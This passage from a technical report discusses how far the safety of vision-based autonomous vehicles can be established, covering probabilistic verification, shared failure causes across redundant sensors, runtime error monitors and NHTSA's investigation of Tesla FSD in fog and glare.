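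The results also differed between steering controllers. With the same perception networks and the same correction, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in six. A test of the perception networks alone would have given all three the same score.

### Probabilities for whole journeys

A contract has to hold without exception, which is hard to show for a learned model. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead calculate the probability that a whole run is safe. Their method works as follows:

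1. Divide the possible states into small tiles, for instance by position and speed.
2. Place the system in each tile many times and count how often its perception model returns each estimate.
3. Calculate an exact binomial interval for each of these frequencies.
4. Use a model checker, a program that works through the possible sequences of states, to find the lowest probability of a safe run that is consistent with the intervals.

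The conclusion combines a confidence level for the data with a probability of safety. For example, with 95% confidence in the data, at least 99% of runs are safe. One case study starts from the kind of noise test this report covers. A network estimates a car's position in a valley from images with Gaussian noise, and a controller has to drive the car up a hill within 200 steps. The data consist of 100 noisy images in each of about 1,000 tiles. From two states already close to the top, the car reaches its goal with a probability of at least 99.91%.

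These lower limits can be much too pessimistic. In a simpler task, the agent succeeded in every run in its original environment, but the calculation guaranteed only a 58% chance of success. Tile size also has a large effect. In one comparison, halving the tiles' width raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same system. Smaller tiles make the model larger, and both case studies had only two state variables.

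The assumption about perception errors is a more serious problem for a safety case. The method samples the environment independently at each time step, so once the state is known, an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. This is true of independent Gaussian noise, but a smear on the lens affects every image in the run. If the data combine runs with clean and dirty lenses, the model checker treats the lens as though it could change between clean and dirty at every step. For the detector with a 1% miss rate, this would be like using a probability of 10⁻²⁰ when the true one was close to 1%. A developer could include the lens's condition in the state, but would then need data for every combination of tile and lens condition.

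Peper and colleagues measure whether the intervals still fit when the system moves to a new environment. Their confidence that the intervals fit was 65% to 78% in the original environment and zero in each of ten altered environments. But these changes were easy to notice, because the agent succeeded in at most about half its runs in the altered environments. They excluded smaller changes because they could not establish whether the original model still applied. Their overall figure is the median over all the tiles, so it can be high even if the intervals fit badly in nearly half of them.

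### Redundancy and shared causes

When evidence about one model is weak, a common response is that other sensors provide redundancy. If the camera misses a pedestrian, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) may still detect the person. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) describes a race car that used lidar and cameras separately to locate the markers along the track. This redundancy and a module that identified faulty sensors let the car keep driving safely after any one sensor failed.

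A system with several sensors can still fail if one sensor fails. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that the traditional design combines camera, radar and lidar data in a single channel, which relies on all three. If mud covers the camera, the combined result may be wrong even though the other sensors work. The paper recommends separate channels that can each operate the vehicle safely if the other is unavailable.

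Even separate channels can fail together. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1% of pedestrians overall, and the car fails to brake only if both miss the same person. The result depends on when the misses occur:

| When the channels miss pedestrians | Both miss |
|---|---|
| Independently, in all conditions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each misses half in fog, which is present 1% of the time | 1 in 400 |
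| Camera misses half in glare, lidar half in fog, each present 1% of the time | 1 in 13,000 |

In the last two rows, the rest of each channel's misses are spread evenly over all other conditions, and fog and glare never coincide. Compared with independent channels, joint misses are 25 times as common when the channels share a weakness and slightly rarer when their weaknesses differ. A tester who knows only that each channel misses 1% can't tell these systems apart. The two channels need to be tested on the same scenes, including some with the conditions most likely to affect both.

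*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats it as reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under glare, because the sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distances. The paper also describes faults that a second sensor doesn't protect against. Software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can shift the positions a sensor reports while the sensor appears healthy, and giving more weight to the sensor that seems better doesn't correct the shift.

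Learned models may also have weaknesses in common. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) tested this with networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. The preliminary results indicate that networks can't be assumed to fail independently, even when they use different data sources. Two views of a digit are much more alike than camera and radar data, so the results don't show how strongly real sensor channels depend on each other.

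### Monitors that watch for errors

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the perception model is wrong and triggers a safe response. Ferreira and colleagues survey monitors that inspect the model's input, internal values or output, and others that compare its output with data from another sensor. They conclude that current research doesn't show which monitors work best. Researchers evaluate their monitors in different ways and report conflicting results, and when Ferreira and others retested several published methods, the results were unsatisfactory.

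Some monitors detect unfamiliar inputs instead of errors. Ferreira and colleagues argue against judging monitors by how well they do this, because a model can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones. They also recommend evaluating a monitor within the whole system. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, whereas missing a pedestrian can be fatal.

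False alarms are a problem too. One common score measures how many errors a monitor catches when it is set to accept 95% of correct answers. At 30 frames a second, a monitor with that setting would reject about 1.5 correct answers every second, so a car could not brake at every alarm. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms if they were independent, but it would also delay the response to a real error.

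Some monitors can miss lasting errors entirely. One method checks for flickering, since a real object shouldn't repeatedly appear and disappear between frames. This can reveal when a detector misses a pedestrian in every other frame, but not when it misses the pedestrian in every frame, because that produces no flicker. Comparing two cameras also won't reveal the error if fog hides the pedestrian from both. Lidar can check whether something is in the road but is less useful for checking purely semantic answers, such as what a sign means.

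Even after a correct alarm, the system must respond safely. Ferreira and colleagues found that complex systems that depend on cameras often respond by braking hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway, or by returning control to a human driver, who may not have time to react. A simpler backup controller would avoid both problems, but it is hard to build one that doesn't also need machine learning to interpret the scene.

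### What field investigations add

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), and its monitor both appear to have failed. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after a car using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. The article describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras. The monitor is a separate function that should detect when visibility has become too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

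NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis in 2026. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning function, but according to further analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

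An engineering analysis is NHTSA's last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by Electrek, reports that NHTSA's latest step was to send Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. One concerns an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from two models. NHTSA is also looking into a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

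Such cases can show that a condition occurs on real roads and that the protections around the model can fail in that condition. They are good evidence that a safety case for a camera-based car should cover glare, fog and dust, and that its tests should include the monitor that warns the driver and the driver's time to respond. If that monitor judges visibility from the same cameras as the detector, one cause can disable both.

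NHTSA can't calculate a failure probability from the nine incidents without knowing how far the cars had driven with FSD in poor visibility. Nine incidents in 100 million kilometres would be ten times the rate of nine in a billion. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

Field data can also show that a fault is less dangerous than it seemed. NHTSA had been investigating 695,000 Teslas since 2022 because they slowed down unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the case in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The closure doesn't rule out that the cars sometimes braked without reason.

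The crashes also don't show what tests Tesla ran. Tesla might have left glare out of its tests, tested it with artificial images that were too easy, or found the weakness and relied on the warning to the driver. Any of these could have led to the same crash. The request about the radar document covers test records, the underlying data and internal messages, so Tesla's answers might show which explanation is right.
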